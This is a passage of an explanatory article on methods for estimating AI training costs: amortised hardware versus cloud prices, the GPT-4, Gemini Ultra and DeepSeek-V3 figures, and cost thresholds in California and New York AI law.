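The method starts with the acquisition cost, which is the price of the chips, the servers and the network connecting them. Hardware is still worth something after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value it loses during the run, called the amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses value because newer chips do more computing per dollar. At their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and half after 26 months.

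The calculation has two steps:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip / 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

amortised cost = start value per chip × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.322

The years in the first formula run from the announcement of a Google chip, or from 90 days after an Nvidia chip goes on sale, to the start of training. In the second formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly depreciation rate in natural logarithms (0.14 × ln 10). Multiplying by a fixed rate is an approximation, since depreciation slows as the value falls, but the error is small for normal runs. Even for a run lasting a full year, the approximation gives a loss of 32% of the starting value, compared with 28% by the exact formula.

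Electricity is an additional cost, which depends on the chips' rated power, the share of that power they draw in practice (75% for Nvidia chips, 43% for Google's), the overhead for cooling and the price of industrial electricity.

GPT-4's amortised training cost is much smaller than the price of its hardware, which would have cost $800 million to buy. The method implies that training started around May 2022, about 21 months after the A100 became available. By then the hardware had kept 57% of its value, or $455 million. A 95-day run used up about 8% of that, or $38 million. Adding a few million dollars for electricity brings the total close to the published $40 million.

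This figure is low partly because the formula leaves out the cost of hours when the cluster is idle, interest on loans, the data centre building, and maintenance.

### What each figure for GPT-4 measures

| Figure for GPT-4 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value and electricity used up by the final run |
| $78 million | Rent for the same hardware during the final run |
| $90 million | Hardware value used up by the whole project, including experiments |
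| Over $100 million | Sam Altman's figure for training, without a breakdown |
| About $500 million | Yafah Edelman's estimate, on the scale of a hardware purchase |
| $800 million | Price of buying all the hardware outright |

The $90 million comes from scaling up the final run to cover the whole project. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a project takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is thin, but each example shows computing beyond the final run. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone add 14% to the computing for the main run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and smaller models took about 63% of the computing for BLOOM.

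Staff are a further cost. Researchers, engineers and managers account for 29% to 49% of the development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra if their company shares are included. These percentages rest on rough guesses. For most of the models, the team counted the people credited on the paper (284 for GPT-4), assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the project, and used a median yearly cost of $330,000 per full-time person.

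Hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total in the same four projects. If GPT-4 falls in that range, $90 million of hardware implies a full development cost of about $140 million to $190 million. That fits Altman's "more than $100 million". He may have included more costs than the $78 million estimate does, so his remark doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Edelman's $500 million is harder to reconcile with the $800 million. Divided among 25,000 chips, it comes to $20,000 per chip, while Cottier and colleagues' prices imply $30,600. The difference is within their margin of error for purchase costs, and both figures are several times the rental cost.

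The relevant cost figure depends on whether a developer already owns a cluster. A company that does can treat the amortised cost as the price of one more training run, but a newcomer has to pay to rent or buy the hardware.

### Why Gemini Ultra becomes cheaper than GPT-4

At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. Its amortised cost is $30 million, a quarter less than GPT-4's. Switching from cloud prices to amortised cost roughly halves GPT-4's figure but divides Gemini Ultra's by more than six.

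The difference comes from the price of Google's chips. Google rents out TPUs but has never sold them, so there is no public purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated two values for a TPU v4. The lower one, $2,203, is a manufacturing cost scaled from that of Nvidia's H100, and it leaves out Google's research and development. The higher one, $12,119, is what an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have sold for, including Nvidia's markup. They used the geometric mean, $5,176. By comparison, an Nvidia A100 cost $15,000, although its rated performance is only 13% higher.

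To get the cost of an installed chip, they multiply by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network. The TPU v4 dates from 2021 and Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so two years of depreciation is a reasonable assumption:

$5,176 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $10,440 installed

$10,440 / 10^(0.14 × 2) ≈ $5,480 at the start of training

$5,480 / 8,760 × 0.322 ≈ $0.20 per chip-hour

The same steps give about $0.64 for GPT-4's A100s. At $0.20 per chip-hour, the 101 to 168 million chip-hours reconstructed for Gemini Ultra would cost between $20 million and $34 million. Electricity adds roughly $3 million, assuming 35 megawatts of power capacity (estimated by Cottier and colleagues), around 100 days of training (from Stanford HAI's 2025 edition) and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The published $30 million is near the middle of the resulting range.

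The new ranking therefore depends on how TPUs are valued. Gemini Ultra would cost about $15 million if they were valued at manufacturing cost alone, and about $65 million, again more than GPT-4, if they were valued at the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Using the cloud price can also be justified even though Google owns the chips, because if customers would have rented them, Google gave up that income by training its own model.

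### How accurate the estimates are

Cottier and colleagues give 90% ranges for their estimates, expressed as multiples of the central figure:

| Measure | Nvidia chips | Google chips |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortised cost with electricity | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

GPT-4's amortised cost could therefore be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million, and Gemini Ultra's from $6 million to $150 million. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the two figures don't prove that GPT-4 cost more. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chip-hours and the price of the chips. The depreciation rate matters less. Lowering it to 0.10 cuts the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 adds 10%.

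Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method over cloud prices for the largest models where the data allow it. But it was no more accurate for the two models whose actual costs are known. The amortised estimates were about a third too low for BLOOM and 65% too low for OPT-175B. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they are a reason to suspect that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is too low.

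The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. Amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud costs grew 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 2.1 to 3.1. The TPU problem still has some effect on the growth rate, which rises to about 3-fold a year for amortised costs when models trained on Google's chips are excluded.

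### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. The calculation is the same kind as HAI's:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules, and $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so training took about 57 days. The total covers the full training of the released model but excludes salaries, the price of the cluster, and earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data.

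The right figure to compare it with is HAI's $78 million for GPT-4, which has much the same exclusions. On that basis DeepSeek-V3 cost about one fourteenth as much. Part of the saving comes from doing less computing. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the operation-counting method, that makes:

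6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from a lower cost per operation, which is unsurprising for chips a generation newer than the A100.

Critics objected that DeepSeek had spent far more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as it used for V3. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, an affiliated investment firm, and the two used them for trading, running models, research and training. Stanford HAI mentions the dispute in a footnote, noting that counting salaries, equipment and research would make the development cost much higher.

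Both sides can be right, because $5.6 million is a plausible rental cost for one run, while the critics mean the cost of a laboratory that can do such runs. If DeepSeek's experiments used as much computing relative to the final run as in Cottier and colleagues' estimate, computing for the whole project would have cost between $7 million and $22 million at the same rental price. Comparing the $5.6 million with Altman's $100 million or the $800 million purchase price makes the gap look much larger than it was.

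### Later models and the billion-dollar run

The 2025 edition of the Index again based its estimates on cloud prices, with Epoch AI's help. Stanford HAI estimates that training cost $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, $107 million for xAI's Grok-2 and $41 million for Mistral Large. None of these 2024 models cost more than Gemini Ultra. Costs may still have been rising, since HAI could get estimates for only a few models that year and says that companies were disclosing less about their training.

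Some of the older figures changed too. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each rose by about $1 million, to $79 million and $192 million. The original Transformer fell from $930 to $670, and Llama 2 70B from $3.9 million to $3 million. Anyone quoting these costs should name the edition, especially for the small early models, whose revisions are large enough to change a growth rate.

The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs, but it gives a reason such estimates have become difficult. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time or dataset size of several of their most resource-intensive models. The remaining estimates have wide ranges. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI's inputs give a training cost of about $130 million if every input is at its lowest and $1.2 billion if every input is at its highest.

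These ranges matter for the best-known forecast in Cottier and colleagues' paper, that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The forecast refers to amortised hardware and electricity for the final run. It starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applies 2.4-fold growth for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The low and high ends of the growth-rate range give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, not counting the uncertainty about GPT-4 itself. The trend based on cloud prices reaches $1 billion sooner, around the end of 2025.

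With less than a month to go, the forecast looks about right, or somewhat late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. If so, the industry reached that cost more than two years early. Electrical power provides a check that doesn't rely on an executive's word. Cottier and colleagues found that the power capacity needed for the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year, which would take Gemini Ultra's 35 megawatts to about 90 by February 2025. Grok 3, which xAI released that month, drew more than 100 megawatts according to HAI's 2026 edition, so the power needed for the largest runs was still growing at least as fast as the trend.

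A single run costing $1 billion would also be well within the leading companies' means. Anthropic spent about nine times that, $8.945 billion, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), an article on the company's October filing for a stock market listing. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend far more in future. Neither figure is the cost of training a model, and dividing either by the number of models released would not give that cost.

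### Cost thresholds in law

California's legislature tried to write the cloud-price measure into law. Its AI safety bill SB 1047, passed in August 2024, covered a new model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Specifying the method mattered because Gemini Ultra would cost far more than $100 million at cloud prices but far less on the amortised measure.

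Gemini Ultra would not have been covered anyway, because its estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations were half the required number. At Gemini Ultra's cost per operation, a model that just reached 10²⁶ would have cost about $380 million, so the cost test would have excluded almost nothing at first. It would have begun to exclude models as computing got cheaper. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the same amount of training would cost $170 million. If prices kept falling by 30% a year, the rate in HAI's 2025 edition for hardware of a given performance, that cost would have dropped below $100 million around the middle of 2026.

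Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the cost test. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of over $100 million at cloud prices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, replacing the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is much easier to establish than training cost because companies already have to account for it.
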